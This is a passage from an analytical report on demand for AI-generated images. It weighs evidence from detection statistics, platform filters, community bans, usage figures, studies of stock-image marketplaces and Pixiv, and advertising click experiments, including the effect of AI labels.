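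### How common AI images are

Good measurements for particular platforms are scarce. The Twitter study described earlier found generated faces in about one in 1,900 profile pictures, but that was in 2024, and profile pictures may be very different from posts. The study of Facebook pages covered only pages already known to post AI images.

Counting is difficult because detection software makes mistakes. If a detector catches a share s of generated pictures and wrongly flags a share f of real ones, the true share of generated pictures is

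true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated pictures and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. If it flags 300 pictures out of 10,000, only about 1.1% of the 10,000 are generated, and roughly 200 of the 300 flagged pictures are real. If the error rate on real pictures were 3%, the same result would be consistent with no generated pictures. The problem is worse for generated faces on Twitter because they are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one real face in 1,000 would raise about 15,000 false alarms among 15 million accounts, twice the number of generated faces that the researchers reported.

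An estimate that "a third of the pictures on this site are AI" means little without the detector's error rates on similar pictures. A detector tested on Midjourney portraits from 2023 may do much worse on an image of a kitchen made with this year's ChatGPT. Viewers' impressions are not a reliable alternative, because people often misjudge recent images.

### Filters and platform rules

Platforms have mostly tried to reduce slop without banning it. Pinterest added tools for filtering out AI-generated pictures. In July 2025, the search engine DuckDuckGo introduced a setting that hides AI images in its image search. The setting uses lists of websites known for AI images, so it misses those on other sites.

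TikTok joined the group behind the C2PA standard and expanded its automatic labels. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026. YouTube had also built Google's video generator into its short-video service to make creation more "effortless", so it is encouraging people to make AI videos while trying to control the slop. Meta has been more welcoming, and one of its vice presidents said he expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms in the same way as human ones.

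Reddit is unusual in having published a figure for the effect of its measures. The Star reports that Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% compared with a year earlier. The 20% is Reddit's own figure, and the company can't easily count the spam that its systems failed to recognise. The figure also covers spam whether or not AI made it, so it shouldn't be quoted as a fall in AI images.

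### Bans by communities, markets and museums

Communities built around a shared interest are often stricter. The art-sharing sites Newgrounds and Fur Affinity banned AI-generated art in 2022. Many online houseplant groups have also banned AI content, but they struggle to stop accounts that post it in bulk.

After the moderators of the *Twin Peaks* Reddit forum decided to allow AI art, fans of the television series forced a ban by flooding the forum with generated pictures of the show's hero, Agent Dale Cooper. 404 Media's *Pissed-off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop* reports that the moderators gave in after about two days and deleted the pictures. The protest showed that a determined group could make the forum unpleasant, but not how much AI art sincere fans would have posted or how many of the silent members minded.

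In early 2026, after complaints, the British Museum removed AI-generated pictures it had shared on social media, including one of a woman in a blue dress studying documents in a display case. The museum called the pictures "user-generated" and said it doesn't post AI-created images itself, according to PetaPixel's *British Museum Deletes AI-Generated Pictures After Backlash* (2026).

In December 2025 the Vault artists' collective in Belfast banned AI-generated work from its annual Christmas market. The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025) quotes the co-organiser Jonathan Brennan: "We have to take a stand." The organisers argued that AI cannibalises the work of badly paid artists.

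The following summer Belfast Exposed, a photography gallery in the same city, showed Sheridan's images. Objectors called them AI slop, while the gallery's chief executive defended showing them. Sheridan said they took "far more than pressing a button", and a photographer writing for Digital Camera World agreed, despite hating generative AI and wanting it to disappear. The photographer thought that going back and forth with a program until it produces the picture you imagined is creative, but also thought these pictures looked like a dystopian version of the *Kill Bill* films.

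Sheridan's effort is a good reason not to call the images slop. But a photographer could accept that Sheridan worked hard and still think the photography gallery should have given the wall space to someone with a camera. People could also still object to how the generator's makers obtained their training data.

### What a ban shows about demand

Bans like these, if anything, suggest that somebody wants AI images, though people sometimes cite them as proof that nobody does. If no customer would buy an AI print, a market would hardly need to ban them, because traders would soon stop bringing prints that didn't sell. The organisers may have acted before any arrived, but a ban makes most sense if they expected traders to try selling them.

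The reasons for the bans also vary. Vault banned AI prints to protect artists' incomes. A houseplant group has to stop false advice and pictures of plants that don't exist, and its volunteers can't inspect every post. Both reasons would apply even if most visitors liked the images.

A ban can still meet a real demand for places without AI. Shoppers who can't tell a generated print from a painted one may value a market where someone else has checked. If they travel further or pay more to shop there, that is good evidence that they want this. The ban alone isn't good evidence, because the same people might have come anyway for other reasons.

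Optional filters could provide better evidence, since each user decides separately. If most people who knew about Pinterest's filter switched it on and left it on, that would strongly suggest they didn't want AI pictures there. Low use would be harder to interpret, because many people never open the settings menu.

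## What people make, look at and buy

Image generators have a great many users, which shows that people want to make AI images. OpenAI counted more than 3 billion new images a week in September 2026 and 4 billion a week by 4 November, or more than half a billion a day. The later total includes Codex, the company's tool for programmers, which the September announcement didn't list, so some of the growth may come from a wider count.

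AI companies publish most of the figures on how many AI images people make. The best evidence on what people look at and buy comes from websites where AI images compete with human work.

### The Ghibli craze and a billion pictures in India

OpenAI built its image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025. Users soon discovered that it could redraw photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*, and they filled social media with Ghibli-style pictures of their families, pets and favourite jokes. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, by the economists Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had added a million users in an hour. It also quotes Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, who called the pictures "unauthorized" and said that they treat Ghibli "so cheaply".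 The studio had made no official statement by April 2025.

The million new users are evidence of intense interest, but Altman presumably chose an exceptional hour, and the figure doesn't measure how many of them came back. The craze supports both sides of the quarrel, because huge numbers of people wanted these pictures, largely for a look that human animators had spent decades developing. Many of the users were presumably Ghibli fans, as were some of the people who objected.

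India had a similar boom a year later. Rediff's *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India* (2026) reports that people there made more than a billion images in less than a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April, or at least 37 million a day. Popular prompts included "Cinematic Portrait Collage", "Underwater Portrait" and "Chibi Sticker Pack" (chibi is a Japanese style of small, big-headed cartoon figures). OpenAI said the Indian images had more to do with fashion, fandom and "digital identity" than with traditional office work.

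### What people ask Google's generator for

Google has published a more detailed account of what people ask for. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2.1 million conversations with the company's Nano Banana models from the first three months of 2026. The conversations contained 5.2 million prompts, an average of about two and a half per conversation.

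Because the photographs people upload are so private, the researchers used software to group similar conversations and describe each group, without looking at any pictures or reading individual prompts themselves. The software also added random noise to the statistics so that nobody could work out from them what a particular user had typed.

Some clusters sound like private amusement, such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing" and "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". Nearly 80% of conversations in the social and viral clusters involved pictures of people, and the typical social user seems to want a striking portrait more than a joke. Argentina had the highest share of conversations asking for something absurd or humorous, at only 2.6%, and no country reached 1% for memes.

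Other clusters concern work or study. Teachers and students asked for diagrams and worksheets, and homeowners tried out furniture and paint colours. Small businesses probably account for many of the logos and brochures, since Google's software didn't recognise most of the brands users mentioned. Restaurant menus with food pictures and prices, event flyers, and realistic photographs of cakes also formed clusters. People photograph and mock these kinds of AI image in public, so at least some of the mocked pictures come from real demand among people who run cafés and events.

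Tucker-Ray and colleagues also counted the artists named in prompts, searching only for the 200 artists whom people look up most often on Google. Rembrandt came first, followed by Salvador Dalí and Francisco Goya. Only two of the top 25, Banksy and Eduardo Kobra, are still alive. The count does not settle whether illustrators are right to fear imitation, because a working illustrator with 20,000 followers could not have been among the 200 names.

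The study can't show what share of AI images is made for fun, work or study, because the researchers picked five kinds of use in advance and dropped conversations whose purpose was unclear. They kept leisure clusters only if these matched trends they already knew about from the press and social media, so someone who asks for a dragon to hang above a child's bed may not appear in the results. All twelve researchers work for Google or its AI laboratory, though they describe the study's limits carefully.

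### What the totals leave out

Google says people had made more than 50 billion images with Nano Banana by May 2026. That figure and OpenAI's 4 billion a week include images that nobody kept. If a woman wants a birthday card showing her brother on a camel, and the first seven attempts get his face wrong, the company counts eight images even though she prints only the last. A better generator might have needed only two attempts, so a high total can partly reflect failed attempts.

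In the social clusters, users were about twice as likely to discard a picture and start again with nearly the same prompt as to ask for a small change. Cambodia had the highest national rate of complete restarts, at 21% of conversations. Some people just enjoy seeing another version, so a restart doesn't always mean disappointment.

Much of this use is also free, and making a free picture shows only that the user thought it worth a minute or so of their time. Paying $20 a month is stronger evidence that someone wants the tool, but the image totals don't separate paying users from the rest, and a ChatGPT subscription covers much more than pictures.

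The totals don't show how many people are involved. OpenAI's count includes images that other companies' software requests automatically. A retailer that generates 100,000 backgrounds for shoe photos adds as much to the total as 100,000 families who make one portrait each. Neither company says how many of the images anyone besides their maker saw. Tucker-Ray and colleagues couldn't tell whether users shared their pictures outside Google's chatbot.

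These gaps matter less for the claim that nobody wants to make AI images. Even if people threw away nine pictures out of ten, OpenAI's users would still keep 400 million a week. But we need evidence about buyers and viewers to learn whether anyone wants AI images made by other people.

### A marketplace that let AI images in

Stock-image marketplaces sell ready-made pictures. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest, which announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images and put the policy into effect about six months later. Sellers had to label any picture made wholly or partly with AI, and buyers could see and filter by the label. The marketplace checked pictures for undisclosed AI and could suspend sellers who lied.

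Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a fixed number of pictures, and an AI picture counts toward that number just as a human-made one does. The artist receives a third of the price, for example about $1 per picture on a $30 plan for ten pictures.

Sales might have grown even without the policy change, so Goldberg and Lam used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group it didn't. The marketplace had banned AI images of real brands for legal reasons, so searches for brands such as Starbucks could serve as the comparison group.

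Suppose that monthly sales of lighthouse pictures, where the marketplace allows AI, rise from 100 to 150. Over the same period, sales of pictures of a famous trainer brand, where it bans AI, rise from 200 to 240. The method compares the two proportional changes:

effect = (150 / 100) / (240 / 200) − 1 = 1.5 / 1.2 − 1 = 25%

Sales of lighthouse pictures rose by 50%, from 100 to 150, while sales of the trainers rose by 20% without any AI. If lighthouse sales would also have risen by 20% without AI, to 120, then AI images account for the other 30, an increase of 25% over 120. This method works only if sales in both groups would have changed in the same proportion without the policy.

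Goldberg and Lam studied 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brands, covering about 3.3 million pictures by 62,000 artists. They reported 78% more new images a month and 39% more sales where AI images were allowed. The number of artists active in a month rose by 88%, but the number who worked without AI fell by 23%. Sales of non-AI pictures also fell, so buyers were replacing some human work with AI images as well as buying more pictures overall.

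The 78% figure for the increase in new images is probably too low. Goldberg and Lam measured changes on a logarithmic scale and got 0.786, which they apparently read as a percentage in the introduction. The correct conversion is e^0.786 − 1, or 119%, the figure they give later in the paper. The same conversion changes the 39% rise in sales to about 48%, and gives a fall of about 32% in sales of non-AI pictures.

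A newer version of the study has different numbers again. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gave these results in the abstract of a talk that May:

| Change where AI images were allowed | Goldberg and Lam, 2025 | Goldberg, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New images | +78% (+119% converted) | +136% |
| Total sales | +39% (+48% converted) | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% (converted) | −28% |
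| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |

Both versions agree on the direction of every change. The sizes are much less certain, since the headline estimate of the rise in total sales more than doubled from one version to the other. Goldberg has also become less enthusiastic about the variety of AI images. The 2025 paper concluded that they made the selection more varied, but according to the 2026 abstract, they cluster heavily around similar content, which may limit their value, while human artists have moved into niches.

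### How far to trust the sales figures

Goldberg and Lam didn't have the marketplace's sales records, so they could see only whether each picture had ever sold. A photograph that sold 50 times therefore counts the same as one that sold once. They argue that this matters little because buyers want pictures nobody else has used, and 73% of the pictures had never sold. But if the most successful human photographs sell many times, the method leaves out some of what human artists earn.

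The comparison with brands is also imperfect. Before the change, 82% of new pictures in the brand markets sold, against 24% in the others, so the businesses were quite different, although their sales had followed similar trends. Some artists might also have switched from subjects such as lighthouses to branded products such as trainers, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Goldberg and Lam tried other ways of matching the markets and got broadly similar results.

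Some artists stopped uploading before AI images could have taken their customers. In the first six months after the announcement, the number of active non-AI artists fell by about 16% relative to the brand markets. Those who left may have done so in protest, or because they expected their pictures to stop selling. Competition from AI images may explain the later losses.

Goldberg and Lam also report that picture quality improved. They measured quality with a program trained on pictures from before the change to predict from a picture's content whether it would sell, so a "better" picture is one that looks more like what used to sell. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, quotes Goldberg on the departures: "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." That may oversimplify, since an original photographer whose pictures rarely sold would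 count as one of the bad ones.

The results are still strong evidence against the claim that nobody will buy AI images. People bought them even though they could see the labels, could filter AI images out and saved no money by choosing them. Sales grew proportionally most in small, specialised markets, where buyers may previously have found nothing suitable and may not care much how an image was made.

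The share of new pictures that sold in a month fell by about five percentage points, because the number of pictures grew faster than sales. Artists who used AI to upload ten times as many pictures could make up for this drop, but a photographer who spends a day on each shoot could not.

### What viewers did on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website where artists post drawings, mostly in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). It is useful for studying viewers because artists must say whether AI made a picture, and anyone who opens it can see the answer. Viewers can also hide all AI works, though the setting is off by default.

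For *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, Wei and Tyson (2024) collected all 15.2 million works posted on the art-sharing site Pixiv between January 2022 and early January 2024. About 2.5 million were labelled as AI-generated. The number of new works each week rose by more than half between October 2022 and May 2023, but views and comments did not rise with it.

In 2023 the AI works received about 20% of views, some eight percentage points less than their share of new works, and only 12% of comments. But their share of bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures to their own collections, reached 32% in April 2023 and roughly matched their share of uploads.

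Wei and Tyson's best-known result is that human works drew five times as many comments as AI works. This figure covers only comments by people who post human-made art themselves, and they have more reason than most to ignore AI works. The difference among all commenters was smaller. If AI works were 28% of uploads and got 12% of comments, then

comments per human work / comments per AI work = (88 / 72) / (12 / 28) ≈ 2.9

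so human works drew nearly three times as many comments each.

Viewers on Pixiv saved AI pictures about as readily as human ones but commented on them less. One possible explanation is that a comment is partly a message to the artist, and Wei and Tyson suspect that viewers feel human artists are more worth talking to. Another is pornography, which Pixiv allows and which people may well save without wanting to discuss it in public. Adult works rose from about 20% of new uploads to over 30% after AI arrived, and by December 2023 more than half of them were AI-generated.

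AI works also did relatively well in the middle and lower ranks of popularity, but none matched the most popular human works.

### What happened to Pixiv's illustrators

Kim and colleagues studied how the launch of NovelAI's image generator on 3 October 2022 affected artists already on Pixiv. The generator was a subscription service that was unusually good at anime-style pictures. They also used difference-in-differences, comparing illustrators with comic artists.

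The comparison depends on the difficulty that image generators had in 2022 with drawing the same character consistently. An illustration is usually a single picture, but a comic needs its characters to look the same from panel to panel. NovelAI could draw a girl with a guitar, but details of her clothes and the guitar changed in the next picture. In November 2022, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. Comic artists therefore faced much less competition from AI, while changes such as school holidays or a website redesign would affect illustrators and comic artists alike.

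After the launch, illustrators' monthly uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The fall was 14.3% among commercial illustrators, who use their posts to promote things such as paid subscriptions and printed books. It was largest, at about 15%, among the 1% of illustrators who had posted most often. The less productive half posted about 7% more than before, perhaps because some used AI for sketches or details, though Kim and colleagues call this explanation speculative.

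On Pixiv, the people who made AI images and the people who complained about them were largely separate groups. Only about 0.5% of illustrators who were on the site before the launch went on to post mostly AI works, and illustrators who joined afterwards posted about 90% of all the AI content. These AI newcomers averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

Illustrations also got less attention, with the monthly bookmarks per illustration falling by around 30% relative to comics. The drop was larger for characters and series that AI users drew more often, such as those from the video game *Genshin Impact*. Uploads also seemed to fall more for these subjects, but that link was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

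The lost bookmarks don't prove that viewers preferred AI pictures. If 100 drawings share 3,000 bookmarks, they average 30 each. If AI users then add 50 pictures and viewers save no more than before, the average drops to 20, a fall of a third, even if viewers like both kinds equally. Human works could also lose bookmarks because viewers have to scroll past pages of unwanted AI pictures and never reach them. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human and AI works, which would reduce this second problem.

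In the first three months after posting, human illustrations received about 75 bookmarks a month and AI ones about 63, so viewers did save works they could recognise as AI. These AI works all came from people who had been posting before the launch and may already have had followers, so the average newcomer might have done worse.

Both sets of Pixiv data are from the early period of image generators. Kim and colleagues' main analysis ends in March 2023, before Pixiv restricted AI works, and Wei and Tyson's data end in January 2024. AI images have improved much since then, and viewers have seen far more of them, so their reactions today could be warmer or colder. The comparison with comics probably no longer holds, because newer generators are much better at keeping a character consistent. "Manga Comic Strip" was one of the popular prompts in India in 2026.

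### Collectors at Christie's

Christie's auction of AI art in early 2025 made over $700,000 despite a protest by more than 6,000 artists. The buyers knew they were buying AI art, and convenience doesn't explain why they paid auction prices. For a few people, then, AI involvement is no obstacle to owning a work and may even be part of the attraction.

But an auction price depends on the people who want a work most, so two determined bidders can push it up even if everyone else in the room dislikes the work. Some buyers may also have wanted an investment or the artist's name. The protest gathered people who objected strongly and didn't count artists who were indifferent. The sale and the protest show that opinion was divided, but not how many people were on each side.

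### Whether use means approval

The evidence that people make AI images by the billion, buy them and save them is stronger than the evidence that they approve of them. A defender of AI images could argue that this behavior shows what people really think, whatever they tell pollsters.

People can use AI images a lot because they are convenient, without much approving of them. A parish secretary who needs a picture for Sunday's newsletter late on Saturday night may have to choose between an AI image and a blank space. Picking the AI image shows that she prefers it to nothing, but she may still think a drawing by someone in the congregation would have been nicer. Tucker-Ray and colleagues found no clear sign of whether people use AI images in place of other tools or in addition to them, so we don't know how often the alternative was no picture at all.

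Price also affects what people choose. A café owner who generates a menu for free might have hired an illustrator if both had cost $200. AI and human pictures cost buyers the same on the stock marketplace, so those sales are better evidence of preference than OpenAI's totals. Low production costs still had an indirect effect there by letting sellers fill obscure categories with pictures that nobody would have paid a photographer to take.

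Most buyers of stock images choose them for other people to look at. Waikar's examples are writers who want a picture for a blog post and businesses that need one for a pamphlet. These buyers are the consumers who win, according to Waikar's headline. They have some reason to care about their readers' taste, since a business that repels customers loses money. But a reader who finds the picture above an article slightly depressing will probably read the article anyway, and the writer will never hear about it. Goldberg and Lam's results are therefore good evidence of what writers and businesses will accept, but much weaker evidence of what their readers enjoy.

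Many of those readers also won't know that AI made the picture, because the marketplace shows its label to the buyer and the label may not appear beside the finished article. People who linger over an unlabelled picture show that they like how it looks, as did the respondents hostile to AI art who unknowingly chose AI pictures as favourites in the AI Art Turing Test. This doesn't show what they would do if they knew AI had made the picture. Pixiv's bookmarks avoid this problem because viewers can see the AI mark, but the bookmarks come from fans of one kind of art.

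People can also freely and knowingly use something they wish were less common. A small publisher might regret what AI is doing to illustrators and still use AI covers because its rivals do. If it stopped, it would pay more for each book, and illustrators would barely benefit. Its purchases would look the same as those of a publisher with no regrets. The only way to tell the two apart would be to ask them, or to offer them a rule that also bound all their rivals.

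## Advertising: complaints, clicks and labels

Stock-image sales show what buyers will accept on other people's behalf. Advertising comes closer to showing how viewers respond, because online advertisements appear in front of people who didn't ask for them and platforms count the clicks. An advertisement that gets 6,500 clicks from a million views has a click-through rate of 0.65%. Many people also complain about AI advertisements, both online and in polls such as Gallup's, so researchers can compare what people say about these advertisements with how often people click on them.

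Online complaints and ad clicks both come from small parts of the audience, people who are unusually annoyed or unusually interested. At a click rate of 0.65%, more than 99 views in 100 end without a click. Judged by clicks, an image that gains 1,000 extra clicks per million views is a success even if it mildly irritates 100,000 other people.

### Two Christmas campaigns

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released AI-generated remakes of "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 Christmas advertisement in which red trucks drive through the snow. Many viewers called the films soulless, and artists objected that such a rich company could have paid people to make them. Coca-Cola defended the films as a collaboration between human storytellers and AI. A year later it released another AI version, in which polar bears, sloths and other animals watch the trucks go by, and it drew complaints again. The company said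 that work which used to begin a year in advance now took about a month.

Ordinary viewers seem to have liked the films much more than the complaints suggest. System1, which tests advertisements by asking panels of viewers how they feel while watching, gave the AI versions 5.9 stars, the top of its scale. The 2024 film even carried a small line saying that AI had created it. But the original advertisement also scores extremely well, so viewers may have been responding to the familiar trucks and song, which the AI versions kept. Coca-Cola's worldwide sales volume rose by 2% in the last quarter of 2024, but that can't show how viewers responded to the film, because a great many other things affect how much cola people drink.

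McDonald's Netherlands gave up much sooner. In early December 2025 it released a 45-second AI-generated film about the "most terrible time of the year". The film showed burnt biscuits, falling trees and family quarrels, and suggested hiding in McDonald's until January. Viewers called it creepy and depressing, and the company withdrew it within days, calling the episode "an important learning". The production company, The Sweetshop, replied that up to ten specialists had worked on the film for seven weeks and generated thousands of takes. The film therefore took more effort than the word "slop" implies, though few viewers could have known that.

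It's hard to tell how much of the McDonald's backlash was about AI. The film made fun of Christmas, which would have annoyed some people even if human animators had drawn every frame. Coca-Cola's film had a much safer message. The two companies may have differed mainly in how much criticism they would tolerate, since McDonald's withdrawal of its film shows that its managers were worried but not what most Dutch viewers thought.

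Coca-Cola has also changed course. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the company's new "Enjoy Joy" films show friends and families taking part in seasonal activities. A headline in the Spanish trade magazine Reason Why, *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026), says outright that the company has given up AI in this year's Christmas advertisement. The backlash is an obvious explanation, but Coca-Cola might also have wanted something new after two years of AI-generated trucks. If complaints did drive the decision, they outweighed excellent test scores, perhaps because a company that associates itself with good cheer doesn't want a dispute every Christmas about animators losing work.

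These were films, so only some of this applies to still images. A still picture has no sliding wheels or faces that change shape between shots, and people scroll past a banner rather than watch it for 45 seconds. Objections to a rich company saving money on artists apply equally to both. Films and stills can also perform differently with the same audience. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes a study of 21,000 consumers in which personalised AI videos drew more clicks than image advertisements or generic videos, though personalisation may explain much of that advantage.

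### Clicks on ordinary banners

The largest comparison of still images comes from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. In July 2023 it gave advertisers a free tool, the GenAI Ad Maker, which generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from universities including the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard, analysed the results.

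Their data cover about 305,000 advertisements from 3 June to 15 August 2023. Because advertisers choose when to use AI, most of these could not be compared fairly. The researchers therefore looked for "sibling ads", which the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign and product, with at least one using an AI image and at least one using a human-made image. They stopped counting for a whole group when any advertisement in it stopped running, so that successful ones weren't counted for extra days. The final sample was 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers.

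The AI images received 885,434 clicks from about 117 million views, a rate of 0.76%. The human-made images received 1,639,340 clicks from about 253 million views, a rate of 0.65%. The AI images therefore received roughly 1,100 more clicks per million views.

But these totals mix very different products. Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues show some examples in their slides, including unsold gazebos, small electric cars for older drivers and a $200 bonus for opening a bank account. Suppose that gazebo advertisements get clicks from 1.3% of views and laptop advertisements from 0.5%, whoever makes the picture. If the gazebo seller shows AI images in 750,000 of its million views, and the laptop seller in only 250,000 of its million, then

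AI images: (750,000 × 1.3% + 250,000 × 0.5%) / 1,000,000 = 1.1%

human images: (250,000 × 1.3% + 750,000 × 0.5%) / 1,000,000 = 0.7%

The AI images appear to do far better, although the choice of picture made no difference to either seller.

When Exner and colleagues compared siblings only with each other, the advantage disappeared. After they also adjusted for the wording, the price of the advertising space and the visual features of the pictures, AI images got about 4% fewer clicks than human-made ones. The uncertainty ranges from about 13% fewer to 6% more, so the study found no clear difference, but this doesn't prove that the two are equal. AI images also didn't clearly change the share of clicks that led to a purchase.

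Taboola has an interest in this result because it makes the tool and sells the ad space. It also supplied the data. Taboola tells advertisers that because AI images cost almost nothing, equal performance means a higher return. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes. The TUM School of Management (2024) puts the price of a DALL-E 3 image at $0.04, against $100 for one from a freelance designer. The university team's main finding, no clear difference, is less favorable to AI images than the raw rates, which is some reassurance about the team's independence.

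The age of the data is a bigger concern. PPC Land (2026), reporting Taboola's January announcement of the study, dates the campaigns to 2025, but the paper dates them to the summer of 2023. The generator used for the pictures was already eight months old at the time, and viewers had seen far fewer AI images than they have now.

### The penalty for looking like AI

Nobody told Taboola's viewers which pictures were AI-generated. To find out what they might have suspected, Exner and colleagues had five online workers rate each of the 1,751 different images in the sibling groups, from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The raters were often wrong. They rated only 41% of the AI-generated images as probably or definitely AI, and gave 25% of the human-made images the same ratings.

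The raw click rates differ a good deal between the four combinations:

| Picture | Click-through rate | Clicks per million views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-made, doesn't look like AI | 0.79% | 7,900 |
| Human-made, doesn't look like AI | 0.67% | 6,700 |
| AI-made, looks like AI | 0.62% | 6,200 |
| Human-made, looks like AI | 0.55% | 5,500 |

The human-made pictures that people mistook for AI did worst of all, so a garish picture can apparently lose clicks even if a designer made it without AI.

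Exner and colleagues also estimated how the effect of using AI changes with appearance, again comparing siblings. If s runs from 0 for a picture that looks definitely human-made to 1 for one that looks definitely AI-generated, their result is approximately

clicks for an AI image / clicks for an equally AI-looking human image = e^(0.287 − 0.518 × s)

At s = 0 this gives 1.33, so an AI image that looks entirely human-made gets about a third more clicks than a human-made one. At s = 0.5, where raters are unsure, the advantage is 3%. At s = 1 the AI image gets about 21% fewer clicks.

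It is easy to read too much into the formula because the raters' suspicions weren't assigned at random, and a picture may look like AI because of faults that would put people off anyway, such as garbled lettering. The researchers adjusted for 18 visual features, but these can't capture everything that makes a picture unappealing. With that adjustment, the penalty for human-made pictures that look like AI also became too uncertain to rely on. PPC Land's summary, that advertisements that look like AI do worse whoever made them, therefore fits the raw rates better than the full analysis.

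Viewers also rely on some wrong clues. Raters associated strong colours with AI, and AI images did tend to be more colourful. But they also took large faces and attractive composition as signs of a human maker, although the AI images had more of both. Images from newer generators may pass as human-made more easily. Exner and colleagues remade 48 of the AI advertisements with versions of Stable Diffusion from 2024, and raters found the new pictures somewhat less AI-like, though on average they were still unsure whether AI had made them. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* reports a similar outcome from a later test with models from 2024 and 2025.

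### An AI system that learns from clicks

AI had a much bigger advantage in a newer experiment. Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, built a system that generates landscape backgrounds for advertisements and tested it in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Their university paid for the research.

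The system used one model to predict whether the company's managers would accept a picture and another to predict how many people would click on it. It generated a batch of landscapes, learned from the managers' opinions and the clicks, then chose the next batch to be as informative as possible. After nine rounds, the researchers compared its final pictures with a professional designer's and with those of another AI system that optimized only for beauty.

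*AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that the system's pictures had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for the designer's and 0.78% for the beauty-seeking AI's. In the researchers' analysis, the system's set beat the designer's in 99.59% of samples.

The press release doesn't give the total number of views, but Daviet and Nishimura's *Online Appendix* (2026) reports that the system assumed 4,000 views per picture when planning its next batch. With that many views, a click rate of 0.65% means 26 clicks and a rate of 0.98% means 39. Chance could easily move the count for one picture by ten, so the averages over whole sets are much more reliable than any single picture's result.

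The experiment is good evidence that AI-generated landscapes can sell what the company offers, but weaker evidence that AI pictures are better than human ones. The winning system had nine rounds of feedback about what this audience clicks on, and a designer with the same information might have improved too. The beauty-seeking AI is more comparable to the designer in this respect, and its lead was much smaller and its results more variable.

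The lead also shrank. Eighteen months later, in a busy booking season, the system's pictures had a click rate of 3.38% without any retraining, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. That is about 4% more clicks, down from 51% more in the original test. It is still impressive that pictures chosen a year and a half earlier kept up with a new campaign.

### What a label does to clicks

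The experiments so far compared the pictures themselves. *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), by researchers at New York University and Emory University, also tested what happens when viewers learn that AI was involved.

MBI Deep Dives' *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment* describes a study in which researchers used Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E to make two kinds of advertisement to compare with a beauty retailer's real ones. For one kind, they edited the human design, for example by adding a face or a natural scene, but kept the layout. For the other, they generated a whole new advertisement, sometimes with new packaging for the product. Nearly 700 people rated advertisements in a laboratory study. The researchers then ran a four-month campaign for cosmetics brands through Google, which places banners on other companies' websites.

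Wholly AI-made advertisements drew up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts. *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, from Dataïads, a company that sells AI advertising software, gives the click rates as 4.44% and 3.73%. New AI-designed packaging raised clicks by about another 15%. The edited advertisements did no better than the originals, and people in the laboratory found them less realistic.

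Viewers clicked most often on the advertisements in which AI did the most work. In surveys, people say almost the reverse, that they are more accepting of AI when a human does much of the work.

Clicks fell by up to 31.5% when the advertisements carried a notice such as "AI-generated". Summaries of the study differ on which advertisements were compared. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* says the comparison is with unlabelled human-made advertisements, and Dataïads likewise compares a click rate of 2.56% for labelled advertisements with 3.73% for human-made ones. But Dataïads also says that the labels were added to otherwise identical advertisements, which suggests that the 31.5% is the effect of the label.

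If labelled AI advertisements got 2.56%, they did 42% worse than the unlabelled, wholly AI-made ones at 4.44%, although the labelled group also included edited advertisements, which were weaker to begin with. If the label instead reduces an advertisement's result by 31.5%, a wholly AI-made one would fall from 4.44% to about 3.04%. On either interpretation, adding the label turns AI's advantage over the human expert's design into a disadvantage.

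The campaign was small by the standards of online advertising, with 105,999 views and 4,026 clicks across ten versions, averaging about 10,600 views and 400 clicks each. That is enough data to be fairly confident about the direction of the label effect, but not its exact size. The researchers measured clicks, not sales, so some of the people the label put off might never have bought anything.

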